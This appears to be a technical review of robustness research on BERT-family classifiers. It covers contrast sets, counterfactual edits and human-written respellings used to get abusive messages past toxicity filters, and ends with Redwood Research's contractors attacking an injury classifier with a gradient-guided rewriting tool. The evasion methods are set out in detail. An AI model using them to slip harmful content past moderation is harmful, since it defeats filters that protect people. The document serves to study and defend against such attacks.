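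When there are two possible labels and an edit reverses the correct one, a model that gives both versions the same label gets exactly one of them right. BERT gave both versions the same label for about 22% of the reviews. DistilBERT's percentages correspond to 88 pairs with the same label for both versions and only two pairs with both labels wrong. For RoBERTa on the claims, the counts were 40 and six out of 217 pairs. All three models were too insensitive to these edits, although synonym attacks make the same kinds of model look too sensitive.

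Gardner and colleagues warn that a contrast set can reveal a fault but can't show that a model has none, since nobody can write every possible edit. This matters most for the film reviews, where each original is paired with only one of the many edits that could reverse its label.

### Crowdworkers reversing the same reviews

The 488 reviews came from an earlier paper, *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowdworkers to revise 2,440 IMDb reviews, mainly to provide better training data. The workers had to make the opposite label correct, keep the review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. In pilot tests, each revision took about five minutes. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%.

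Some workers replaced adjectives or changed a rating from 3 out of 10 to 8 out of 10. Others made subtler edits. One changed the description of a world from "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic", and another put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" to suggest sarcasm.

Kaushik and colleagues measured how closely two workers agreed on where to edit the same review. The average overlap (Jaccard similarity) was 25.5%. It fell from 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens to 16.2% for the longest, which suggests that there are many ways to reverse the sentiment of a long review.

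The researchers then trained classifiers on original reviews, revised reviews or both. The table gives accuracy on the original reviews, then on the revised ones. The LSTM is an older recurrent network that, unlike BERT, was not pretrained on unlabelled text.

| Training reviews | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 87.4 / 82.2 | 79.3 / 55.7 |
| 1,700 revised | 80.4 / 90.8 | 62.5 / 89.1 |
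| 3,400, half of them revised | 88.5 / 95.1 | 81.5 / 92.0 |
| 3,400 originals | 90.2 / 86.1 | 80.4 / 59.6 |
| 19,000 originals | 93.2 / 88.3 | 86.3 / 68.0 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 revised | 93.2 / 93.9 | 88.7 / 79.5 |

The fairest comparison is between the two training sets of 3,400 reviews. Replacing half of the original reviews with revised ones raised BERT's accuracy on revised reviews by 9.0 points and lowered its accuracy on originals by 1.7 points. The LSTM gained far more because its accuracy on revised reviews had been close to chance.

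Part of the gain may come from learning how crowdworkers edit. BERT could tell revised reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, and the mixed training made it more accurate on revised reviews than on originals. The words workers most often inserted to make a review positive included "great", "good" and "best", which are easy clues. The experts' edits seem to have been harder. When Gardner and colleagues trained BERT on the data Kaushik and colleagues had used, it lost 9.6 points of accuracy on the experts' versions, compared with 4.9 on the crowdworkers'.

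The mixed training also helped on texts that nobody had edited, so editing style doesn't explain everything. Compared with training on the same number of originals, it raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

### Words that merely accompany a label

Kaushik and colleagues attribute the failures to words that correlate with a label in the training data but don't cause it. For example, horror films may get more bad reviews than romantic ones, but calling a film a horror film isn't a criticism. Training a classifier only to predict labels doesn't teach it to treat "horror" differently from "dull".

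This can make a classifier both too sensitive and too insensitive. Suppose it adds up word scores and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero, and it has learned −2 for "horror", +2 for "romantic", −1 for "dull" and +1 for "gripping".

| Text | Total | Output | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dull horror film | −3 | negative | negative |
| a gripping horror film | −1 | negative | positive |
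| a dull romantic film | +1 | positive | negative |

The classifier wrongly keeps the same label when "dull" is changed to "gripping" and wrongly changes it when "horror" is changed to "romantic". Setting the scores for "horror" and "romantic" to zero would fix both errors, and the classifier would then label all three texts correctly.

Reversed reviews can provide that correction. Workers who reverse a review of a horror film usually leave "horror" in place, so the word appears equally often with both labels and stops predicting either. Kaushik and colleagues found this in a simple word-weighting classifier. It gave high weights to "horror", "minutes" and "script" as negative words and to "romantic" and "life" as positive ones, but these words stopped being predictive when it was trained on both the original and reversed reviews.

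IMDb contains many such cues. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, searched automatically for phrases that appeared mostly under one label. Phrases such as "30 minutes" and "2 hours" appeared in 1,412 training reviews, 76.7% of them negative. A group of names that included Steven Seagal appeared in 174 reviews, 95.5% of them negative, while a group that included James Stewart appeared in 751, 88.6% of them positive. Ratings such as "3/10" were even more predictive, but they are not accidental cues, since a rating is the reviewer's verdict.

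The evidence that BERT relies on these cues in film reviews is weaker. Kaushik and colleagues deleted from the training reviews the passages that workers had edited. Trained on the remaining words, the LSTM still classified 60.2% of complete reviews correctly, while BERT managed 49.2%, no better than guessing. BERT also lost much less accuracy than the LSTM on revised reviews, which again suggests that it depended less on such words.

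Cues are easier to demonstrate in SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence must be true given the first, contradicts it, or does neither. An LSTM given only the second sentence was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label. The second sentences must therefore contain cues to the label that don't depend on the first.

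On pairs whose first sentence workers had rewritten, the same LSTM scored only 15.4%. This looks like further evidence but follows from the first result. Each original pair had two rewritten versions, one for each of the other two labels. The LSTM couldn't see the rewriting, so it gave all three the same answer. Whenever it was right on the original, it was wrong on both rewritten versions, and whenever it was wrong on the original, it was right on exactly one of them. Its expected score is

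$$\frac{100 - 69.0}{2} = 15.5\%.$$

Although BERT received both sentences and had trained on 500,000 pairs, its accuracy fell from 90.4% on the original pairs to 54.3% on pairs with a rewritten first sentence. This drop is much larger than the one on film reviews and is better evidence that BERT also uses accidental cues.

### Does training on reversed texts help?

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether training RoBERTa on reversed texts also helps it with unfamiliar sentence pairs, as it should if accidental cues are the problem. They trained it on either 8,300 originals and revisions from Kaushik and colleagues or 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. Both versions did about equally well on MNLI, which has the same task with sentences from more varied sources.

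Training on the 1,700 originals and their revisions worked better than training on those originals alone, but adding new ordinary pairs instead would have helped as much. A revision repeats most of its original, so the mixed set contained only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary set. Huang and colleagues see no obvious value in paying crowdworkers to write such revisions as training data if writing a new pair takes no longer.

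The revisions made one of RoBERTa's weaknesses worse. When the researchers added "and false is not true" to the second sentence, which doesn't change the right answer, RoBERTa did worse after training with revisions than after training with ordinary pairs, or even with the originals alone. Workers often create a contradiction by adding a negative word, so the revisions may have taught RoBERTa to associate "not" with contradiction.

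Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why training on counterfactual edits can backfire. Suppose a worker changes the label of "The two children are eating" by replacing "eating" with "drinking". "Two" now appears with both labels, so the classifier learns to ignore it. But "two" can also affect the correct label, so the classifier will fail when another edit changes it to "three".

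They also give a mathematical version of the argument. In a simple linear model, some features genuinely indicate the label and others accompany it by accident. If edits change every genuine feature, the model learns to ignore the accidental ones. If edits change only some genuine features, the model learns to ignore the rest of them too. With equally strong genuine and accidental signals and all variances set to 1, this training does more harm than good if the edited features carry less than

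$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.77$$

of the genuine signal, measured by its squared strength. Real language is not linear, so the 77% isn't a target for dataset builders, but it shows how complete the edits may have to be.

Joshi and He then trained RoBERTa on one kind of edit at a time and tested it on others. Each training set had 1,400 sentence pairs, and the table gives accuracy averaged over five runs.

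| Training pairs | Test: words replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Half with words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Half with words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Training on one kind of edit helped with that kind but hurt with the others shown here. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but the 14-point loss on negation is not. Mixing more kinds of edit into a training set of the same size raised accuracy on MNLI. Collecting more revisions helped less, because workers kept making the same kinds of change. The revisions were better than ordinary pairs only for training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples.

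The diversity of the edits could explain why revisions helped with reviews of other products but not with other sentence pairs. Words such as "great" and "awful" express a verdict in almost any review, so training on edits to them carries over to other products, while two sentences can contradict each other in many unrelated ways. Larger edits may also help by adding variety. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used software to reverse the verdicts of film reviews with looser edits, and training on the results worked better than training on minimal handmade edits in some settings.

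### Does curing one error worsen the other?

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call a model fickle when an edit changes its label but not the right answer, and obstinate when an edit changes the right answer but not its label. They suspected that defences against synonym attacks make models more obstinate.

They reason that replacing several words with synonyms can move a text further, by a model's internal measure of distance, than replacing one word with its opposite. If training makes the model give the same label to every text within that larger distance, the text with the opposite meaning gets that label too.

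They tested this on MNLI and on Quora question pairs, where the model judges whether two questions ask the same thing. The synonym attack could replace any number of words, but the antonym attack could replace only one. The table gives each attack's success rate against BERT. An antonym attack succeeds when BERT keeps its original label.

| Training | MNLI, synonyms | MNLI, antonyms | Quora, synonyms | Quora, antonyms |
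|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| Random synonym swaps | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Successful synonym attacks | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

Random synonym swaps made BERT much less fickle and somewhat more obstinate. RoBERTa showed the same pattern, with antonym failures on MNLI rising from 55.9% to 67.2%. The paper says that training on successful synonym attacks also makes models more obstinate, but BERT's antonym failures fell slightly on MNLI and by almost nine points on Quora, while RoBERTa's rose by one or two points. These figures seem to come from single runs, but they give little reason to think that every defence against synonyms makes models more obstinate.

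The choice of synonyms may have contributed to the trade-off. The random swaps used words with similar embeddings, which can include antonyms, so the training may have directly taught BERT to ignore some reversals of meaning. Xu and colleagues' defence carries a similar risk.

People also didn't check that each antonym changed the right answer. Chen, Ji and Evans acknowledge that some antonyms don't change it, and they chose tasks where they expected most would. When they added or removed negation instead, the trade-off appeared on Quora but was not significant on MNLI.

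Their own method trains on both kinds of edit. For an original $x$, a synonym version $x_f$ and an antonym version $x_o$, it adds the penalty

$$\max(0,\; d(x, x_f) + m - d(x, x_o)),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the model's internal vectors and $m$ is a margin, set to 1. The penalty shrinks as the synonym version moves closer to the original and the antonym version moves away. Both kinds of failure fell compared with ordinary training, and accuracy on unedited texts hardly changed. The model remained more fickle than after random synonym swaps, so there is a price for balance, but reducing one error doesn't have to increase the other.

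### Newer models and machine-written contrast sets

Recent tests of generative models mostly use new edits instead of Gardner and colleagues' sets. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025) used a language model to reverse the sentiment of messages that included Swahili and mixed-language text. GPT-4-Turbo's F1 score rose from 0.960 on the originals to 0.980 on the reversed messages, while Llama-3-8B's fell from 0.783 to 0.349. Some of Llama's drop came from incomplete outputs rather than misreading. The rewriting also tended to replace local shorthand or translate messages into English, which may have made them easier for GPT-4-Turbo.

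*FLUKE* (2025) compares BERT with larger models on many kinds of small edit. In a sentiment task, edits in its "sentiment" category caused failures on 19% of texts for BERT, 14% for GPT-4o, 11% for GPT-5 and 10% for DeepSeek R1. The confidence intervals for BERT (12.5% to 27.8%) and GPT-5 (6.3% to 18.6%) overlap, so the improvement could partly be chance. Stronger models have since replaced all four.

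Language models can write contrast sets far faster than people. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) reports generating 3,000 edited SNLI examples in 90 minutes. People would need 150 hours to write that many at three minutes per edit, the time each edit took for PERSPECTRUM.

Edits written by models may be too easy, though. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked several models to make texts more challenging without changing the right answer. DistilBERT correctly classified 93.4% of the original film reviews, 95.4% of GPT-4o's versions and 84.8% of the experts' versions. The researchers take the higher accuracy on GPT-4o's versions as a sign that those edits don't work as a test.

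That comparison is unfair to GPT-4o, because the experts reversed the right answer and GPT-4o had to keep it. A classifier that is too insensitive to edits will tend to repeat its original answer, which helps it on GPT-4o's versions and hurts it on the experts'. A low score wouldn't prove machine-written edits were good either, since nobody checked their labels. DistilBERT scored only 48.6% on Llama 2 13B's SNLI edits, but those edits changed nearly half the text and may often have changed the right answer.

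In another experiment from the same study, GPT-4 was told to list the words most likely to determine a review's label, then change as few of them as possible to reverse it. Its edits were about the same size as the experts', with an average distance of 0.142 against 0.136, but DistilBERT missed more of the experts' reversals. Among reviews that DistilBERT had originally labelled correctly, its label changed after 97.2% of GPT-4's edits and about 85% of the experts', the second figure being inferred from the accuracy and consistency results. Because GPT-4 targeted the words most likely to determine the label, its edits mostly tested whether DistilBERT responded to obvious sentiment words.

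## Altered spellings that people write themselves

Respelling words is an easy way to try to get an abusive message past a filter while keeping its meaning, unlike the expert edits to film reviews, which changed what a text said. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected more than 600,000 respellings that people had written online and used them to attack BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, with software choosing where to insert them.

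### Grouping spellings by sound

Le and colleagues searched about 18 million texts from nine collections chosen because they contained abuse or sensitive search queries. Their program gives each word a code for its sound, based on Soundex, an old system for matching surnames. Soundex keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Their version also recognises symbols that look like letters and can keep more than one letter at the start, which separates words that Soundex would group together.

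The attacks counted a spelling as a variant of a word if it was within an edit distance of 1 and had the same code, which keeps the first two letters. The code for "nature" is NA360, where 3 stands for "t" and 6 for "r". The typing error "natuee" is one edit away, but losing the "r" changes its code to NA300, so the program would reject it.

These rules are only a rough test of whether two spellings mean the same thing. For example, "later" and "latter" have different meanings but share a code and are one edit apart. The edit limit also seems to ignore capital letters, since in one of the paper's examples a spelling with a new letter and three added capitals counts as a single edit. The limit applies to each word separately, so the attack can respell any number of words in a text.

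### Attacks on three kinds of filter

Le and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to detect toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. For each task, they attacked 200 randomly chosen test texts and repeated this three times. Like TextFooler, the attack starts with the words that most affect the classifier's output. It then tries altered spellings of those words until the classifier labels the harmful text as harmless.

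They compared it with TextBugger, an earlier attack that produces misspellings by rule. In some tests, software first cleaned the text by removing accents, replacing look-alike characters with ordinary letters and running a spelling corrector called NeuSpell. The table gives success rates in per cent for toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying, in that order.

| Attack | Text cleaning | BERT | RoBERTa |
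|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | none | 76 / 94 / 78 | 77 / 87 / 72 |
| Human respellings | none | 72 / 82 / 71 | 84 / 93 / 78 |
| TextBugger | all three steps | 73 / 64 / 70 | 68 / 57 / 66 |
| Human respellings | all three steps | 65 / 64 / 60 | 80 / 91 / 82 |
| Both combined | all three steps | 85 / 79 / 84 | 88 / 93 / 91 |

The paper's summary gives success rates of about 83% against BERT and 91% against RoBERTa, but these are averages for the combined attack in the last row, which includes misspellings that no person wrote. Without text cleaning, the human respellings alone averaged 75% against BERT and 85% against RoBERTa. They probably worked better against RoBERTa because it distinguishes capital letters, while this version of BERT converts everything to lower case.

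These label changes come from a search for the most damaging words and spellings. Random respelling did much less harm to Perspective, a widely used service that scores comments for toxicity. Its reported precision on 200 toxic comments fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when the researchers respelled a quarter of each text, and to 0.82 when they respelled half. Under the combined attack, it fell to 0.12. These figures are presumably the share of comments that Perspective flagged, because precision can't fall if every text is toxic.

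### What readers thought of the respellings

Le and colleagues showed people toxic comments on which both attacks had fooled BERT. Readers saw the original with one version from each attack and chose the version that better preserved the meaning. In a separate task, they chose the version more likely to have been written by a person. Crowdworkers chose the human respellings 82% of the time for meaning and 71% of the time for seeming human. For professional annotators, the figures were 75% and 70%. Each figure is based on only about 50 judgements.

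The summary describes these results as improvements of 50% and 40% over TextBugger. These percentages are relative to an even split in readers' preferences, and don't measure how many more texts kept their meaning. Readers only had to prefer one version to the other, so the preferred version could still have been poor.

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) tested more directly whether misspellings preserve meaning, though software made the misspellings. The original sentiment was still recognizable in 48 of 50 film reviews whose misspellings had fooled a classifier, compared with 49 of 50 unedited reviews. Few of the word-swap attacks preserved meaning nearly as well.

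The human respellings were more realistic. Of 323 variants of five offensive words, 82% were used by at least 50 Reddit commenters, compared with 52% of TextBugger's variants. Realism matters if moderators look for signs of automatic editing, although researchers disagree about whether an attack has to look natural.

### Why an unfamiliar spelling confuses BERT

BERT's vocabulary contains "nature" as a single token, with an embedding learned from many sentences, but it doesn't contain the misspelling "natuee". *Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020) shows that the tokenizer takes the longest piece in its vocabulary from the front of the word, then repeats this with the rest, which produces "nat", "ue" and "e". A reader spots the typing error and recovers "nature" at once, but BERT receives three fragments whose embeddings don't combine into anything like the one for "nature". Fragments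 can also be misleading, as when "rather", mistyped as "rathee", becomes "rat" and "hee".

Splitting a word isn't harmful in itself. The tokenizer also splits "communicates" into "communicate" and "s", but both pieces are common and together they approximate the word well.

Replacing "nature" with "character" carries a different risk. "Character" is a familiar token, so BERT has a learned embedding for it, but "human character" doesn't mean quite the same as "human nature". With a synonym, someone has to check whether the right answer has changed. With a respelling, the main question is whether readers can still recognise the word. (A rare synonym can pose both problems, since the tokenizer may split it too.)

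In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured how much random edits disrupt tokenization. Across five families of tokenizer, changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word altered 1.0 to 1.7. Synonym swaps caused little splitting. Token disruption doesn't fully explain an edit's effect, however, because when character and word edits disturbed the tokens equally, the word edit still moved a model's internal representation about three times as far.

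If splitting is a large part of the problem, models that don't split words should perform better on text with typing errors. Tao and colleagues trained four models the same way to judge sentence similarity, then corrupted 10% of the characters. The one that reads single characters kept 70% of its performance, while the three that use word fragments, including BERT and RoBERTa, kept 49% to 55%. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a model that reads text as an image. At the highest rate of typing errors, BERT's input grew by about 29% and BERT lost 20% to 24% of its accuracy on two tasks, while the image-based model lost 3.5% and 7.2%.

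That advantage may disappear when an attacker chooses the error. Pruthi and colleagues tried every permitted one-character edit to a film-review sentence until one flipped the label. They changed only the inner letters of words with at least four letters. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8%, and that of a recurrent network with single characters as input fell from 70.3% to 32.6%. The accuracy of a similar network with whole words as input fell less, from 79.2% to 58.6%.

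The whole-word network replaces every spelling outside its vocabulary with the same "unknown" token, so it receives the same input for most misspellings of a word. BERT and the character-level network receive a different input for nearly every misspelling, which gives an attacker many more chances to find one that works. High success rates for chosen spellings therefore reflect the number of spellings tried as well as the loss of a familiar token.

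### Which word would a person respell?

A person without access to the classifier can't run such a search, but may have a good idea of which word to change. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, found that typing errors harmed BERT most when they occurred in informative words. Aggarwal and Zesch (2022), in *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, tested whether people can identify those words. They asked three people which words in 100 hateful posts someone evading a filter would disguise, then used the answers to choose one word per post in a larger test.

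When people chose one word to respell, the F1 score for hate speech fell by 13%, averaged over 12 kinds of respelling and several classifiers, including DistilBERT. Choosing the word with the help of a classifier's internal workings also lowered the score by 13%, while choosing at random lowered it by 3% to 5%, so people's intuition was clearly much better than chance. The researchers call the method that uses a classifier's internal workings a white-box attack, but its word list came from an older recurrent network, so it wasn't tailored to DistilBERT. The 13% fall is small compared with Le and colleagues' success rates, probably because only one word changed and nobody searched for the most damaging spelling.

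### A dataset checked by people

A spelling collected from real text may not work in a new sentence, so for *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2025) had people verify the examples in their dataset of human-written respellings. According to the 2023 preprint, workers judged the quality of the examples and the researchers dropped the poor ones. Le and colleagues' attack had no such check on individual texts, so workers might have rejected some of its successful examples.

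Ye and colleagues argue that software-made respellings don't capture every trait of human-written ones, and report that the examples in their dataset differ from those in earlier, software-made datasets of toxic text. They also use their dataset to test how well software can restore the usual spellings and understand the respelled text.

### Fixed edits against a spam filter

In *Evasion Attacks*, presented in March 2026, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer fine-tuned DistilBERT on a public collection of text messages. The model classified 98.75% of 558 test messages correctly. They then edited a small set of the spam messages in a fixed order, without searching for damaging edits. They replaced some letters with similar-looking digits, added spaces and finally appended a polite phrase, recording the probability of spam after each step.

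None of the messages changed from spam to legitimate, and in most of the examples shown the probability moved only slightly. DistilBERT had originally missed one spam message, giving it a spam probability near 0, but the digits raised this to nearly 1 and changed the label to spam. Perhaps the classifier had learned that such spellings are typical of spam.

The study shows that a strange spelling doesn't automatically fool a classifier, but it is weak evidence that DistilBERT is robust. Hummel and colleagues used the 558 messages to measure ordinary accuracy, and they don't state how many messages they edited. If they edited ten that DistilBERT had originally caught, finding no flips would still be compatible with a true flip rate of up to 31%. They describe the test as limited and recommend repeating it on more messages.

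### Correcting the spelling

One defence is to correct misspellings before classifying the text. Pruthi and colleagues trained a separate network to do this. It receives each word's first letter, last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between, and uses the rest of the sentence to predict the intended word. Swapping two inner letters therefore doesn't change its input. If it can't identify a word, it leaves the word alone or replaces it with a neutral one such as "a".

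The table gives BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences, in per cent, when the attacker could choose no edits, one or two.

| Defence | No edits | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Training on random misspellings | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Training on successful attacks | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary spelling corrector | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Word recognition, unknown words kept | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
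| Word recognition, unknown words replaced | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Replacing each unknown word with "a" gave the best protection but lowered accuracy on unedited sentences by two points. Accuracy fell by five points on a task that asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, because the network also replaced correctly spelled names. Better spelling correction didn't always mean better protection. A version that consulted a second network made fewer mistakes in recognising words, but BERT's accuracy after one edit was 73.0%, two points lower than when unknown words became "a". Using the same replacement for every unknown word leaves an attacker fewer different inputs to try.

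Human respellings are harder to correct than rule-generated errors. When Le and colleagues added the spelling corrector NeuSpell to the other cleaning steps, the average attack success rate fell by 14.7 percentage points for TextBugger and by 7.5 for the human respellings. An attacker who can try many variants can keep trying until the corrector misses one.

Cleaning the text can also remove useful evidence. When Hummel and colleagues normalised the spam message that DistilBERT had detected only because it contained digits, its spam probability fell back to nearly 0.

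### Training on misspelled text

In Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, training on misspellings barely helped, and it made BERT more vulnerable to two edits. Le and colleagues had more success training on real respellings from a separate collection of 34 million news comments. This training cut their attack's success rate against BERT from 72% to 41% on toxic comments, from 82% to 30% on hate speech and from 71% to 35% on cyberbullying. It probably worked better because their attacker could not invent new misspellings, as Pruthi and colleagues' could, and was limited to spellings that people had already written, many of which probably also appeared in the news comments.

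The gains were smaller once the attacker could add TextBugger's misspellings. The combined attack still succeeded on 72% of toxic comments, down from 82%, and on 67% of cyberbullying texts, down from 88%. Tao and colleagues likewise found that training BERT on random character errors helped modestly. With 10% of characters corrupted, the model kept 59% of its sentence-similarity performance, up from 52%, but it did slightly worse on clean text.

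Le and colleagues also trained a classifier that receives only the sound codes, so its input is the same for respellings that share a code. Against this classifier, the human respellings succeeded on at most 15% of texts in each of the three tasks. But TextBugger's misspellings often change the code, and the attack combining them with human respellings succeeded on 86% of toxic comments and 92% of cyberbullying texts, slightly more than against an undefended BERT.

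## People attacking a classifier trained to resist them

Training BERT on real respellings helped most against attackers who kept to spellings that people had already used. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar defence against people who could rewrite a text however they liked. The researchers, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, hired contractors to make a classifier miss descriptions of injury in short stories. They then trained the classifier on the resulting texts and had the contractors attack it again.

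After the classifier was trained to resist attacks, contractors using the researchers' rewriting tool took an average of 26 minutes to find a failure, up from 13. Its error rate on ordinary stories did not measurably change.

### The story filter

The classifier is part of a system that continues stories without injuring any characters. A generative model trained on fan fiction receives three sentences and produces a fourth. The classifier then estimates the probability that the new sentence adds an injury. If the probability is above a set threshold, the system discards the sentence and tries again, up to 100 times.

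The ban on injuries was arbitrary. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to study settings where a single failure could be catastrophic, using a rule simple enough for a large team of non-experts to apply. A sentence broke the rule if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, or showed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Illness and death also counted.

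The classifier was a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a close relative of BERT that is pre-trained differently. *DeBERTaV3* (He, Gao and Chen, 2021) describes how a smaller masked language model fills in hidden words while the main network learns to detect which words in the resulting text are replacements. If the smaller model receives "my dog is [MASK]" and fills the blank with "small", where the original had "hairy", the main network should mark the first three words as original and "small" as replaced. Only the main network later becomes a classifier.

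BERT's training makes predictions at about 77 positions in a 512-token text, while the training of DeBERTa-v3's main network makes them at all 512. In a comparison of smaller versions, switching to DeBERTa-v3's method raised accuracy on the sentence-pair task MNLI from 86.3% to 88.8%. The method also trains the network to spot plausible replacement words, which might help against word substitution. But spotting a replaced word is different from recognizing an injury, which the network learned only in fine-tuning.

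### Three kinds of attack

Ziegler and colleagues first trained a baseline classifier on story excerpts they had selected to include more injuries than usual. They then collected examples from three attacks.

| Source of training texts | Number | Share that people labelled as injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Story excerpts | 166,210 | 10% |
| Contractors writing from scratch | 1,492 | 46% |
| GPT-3 paraphrases of the contractors' texts | 12,514 | 21% |
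| Contractors using the rewriting tool | 4,904 | 62% |

In the first attack, contractors wrote their own stories and could submit one when the classifier's injury score fell below 5% and they believed the story described an injury. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased these stories, and the researchers kept only the paraphrases that the classifier classified as harmless. People found injuries in 21% of those, so the classifier was probably right about most of the rest. The paraphrases still went into the training data with the labels people gave them.

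The third attack started from an existing text that described an injury. The tool highlighted the words most likely to affect the classifier's score, using a gradient to estimate how strongly the score would respond to a small change in each word's embedding. Clicking on a word opened a list of replacements, sorted by how much each lowered the injury score. A second DeBERTa model generated the replacements to fit the sentence. The score updated with each edit, but the contractor had to judge whether the text still described an injury.

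The researchers retrained the classifier twice, partway through the first attack and partway through the third. After the second retraining, the average time to produce an adversarial example with the tool rose from 13 to 22 minutes.

The final comparison used four classifiers, each trained on examples from one more attack than the last. The attack examples replaced randomly chosen story excerpts, so every classifier received 166,210 texts, and any gain in robustness came from the kind of training text rather than the amount. About 11% of the final classifier's training texts came from the attacks. All four classifiers were also trained with slight random-looking changes to their inputs, so even the baseline had some defense.

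### An example with no limit on edit size

Ziegler and colleagues reproduce one attack on the classifier trained on the first set of contractors' examples. In the original story, a man looks through binoculars for a survivor in some rubble, and the last sentence mentions "over a hundred bodies in that building alone".

| Time | Change | Injury score |
|---|---|---|
| 3:27 | None | 67% |
| 3:35 | Suggested words, including "rifle" for "binoculars" | 27% |
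| 3:42 | More suggested words throughout | 6.6% |
| 3:42 | A new clause, written by hand | 11% |
| 3:46 | Suggested words near the end | 0.59% |
| 3:46 | A new ending, written by hand | 7.2% |
| 3:48 | More suggested words near the end | 0.34% |
| 3:49 | A small cut, made by hand | 0.26% |
| 3:50 | A longer last sentence, using both methods | 0.20% |

The attacker had to keep editing at a score of 0.26% because this classifier's threshold was 0.208%. The attacker's own edits raised the score twice, and the suggested words lowered it again. By the end, the text described the bodies as "mummified" and "rotting" and the building as a maze, and its last sentence had grown from 17 words to about 40.

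This text would not have qualified in most of the word-swap experiments. TFAdjusted, the strict version of TextFooler, requires each replacement to be very close in meaning to the original word, and "rifle" and "binoculars" are not. Ziegler and colleagues counted an example if people agreed that the finished text described an injury, however far it was from the original. Two contractors labelled each test example, and a third settled any disagreement.

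Under this rule, people judge the right answer directly, which avoids relying on a similarity score that can miss a change in meaning. The rule also makes the results of little use for measuring sensitivity to small edits. They show that the classifier misses some descriptions of injury, and how hard those are to find.

When there is no limit on edits, people disagree instead about what counts as an injury. The first two labellers disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial examples, compared with 0.39% of ordinary ones. In one typical example, a character who has just slit someone's throat remarks that a companion made it look easy the day before, which indirectly implies another slit throat. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, labellers could not answer "unsure" on the test examples, so many borderline cases were labelled as injuries.

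### Errors on ordinary stories

Much of the system's reliability came from accepting a sentence only if its injury score was below about 0.2%. This threshold also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. Readers still rated the filtered continuations nearly as good as unfiltered ones, preferring them about 49% of the time.

The researchers tested the classifiers on 100,033 ordinary excerpts, 2,447 of which contained injuries. The baseline and the final classifier each missed two of the injuries. With so few errors, the true miss rate for either could be from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

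The miss rate is not the same as the share of the system's outputs that contain an injury. The system keeps trying until the classifier accepts a sentence, so a story opening that usually leads to rejected sentences still produces an output. To allow for this, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the failure rate as

$$\hat F = \frac{\sum w(x)\,c(x,y)}{\sum w(x)}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{1}{\hat p(x)},$$

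where the sums cover the accepted test sentences. Here $\hat p(x)$ is the share of 100 new continuations of the opening $x$ that the classifier accepts, and $c(x,y)$ is 1 if the sentence $y$ contains an injury and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a test has one continuation for each of 2,000 openings. The classifier accepts every continuation for half of the openings and one in ten for the other half, so it accepts about 1,100 in total. If one of the 100 accepted continuations from the harder openings describes an injury, the unweighted failure rate is 1/1,100, or 0.09%. But the harder openings would supply half of the system's outputs, so each of their accepted continuations should count ten times, which makes the weighted rate 10/2,000, or 0.5%.

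| Measure | Baseline | After all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary excerpts | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Estimated failure rate of the system | 0.0030% | 0.0022% |
| 95% interval for the failure rate | 0 to 0.0070% | 0 to 0.0056% |
| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

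The two failure rates are too close and too uncertain to show an improvement. Ziegler and colleagues think even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the test could easily have missed a few rare failures with large weights. The baseline had already reduced the share of outputs with injuries from 2.4% to about 0.003%, which left little room for a measurable gain.

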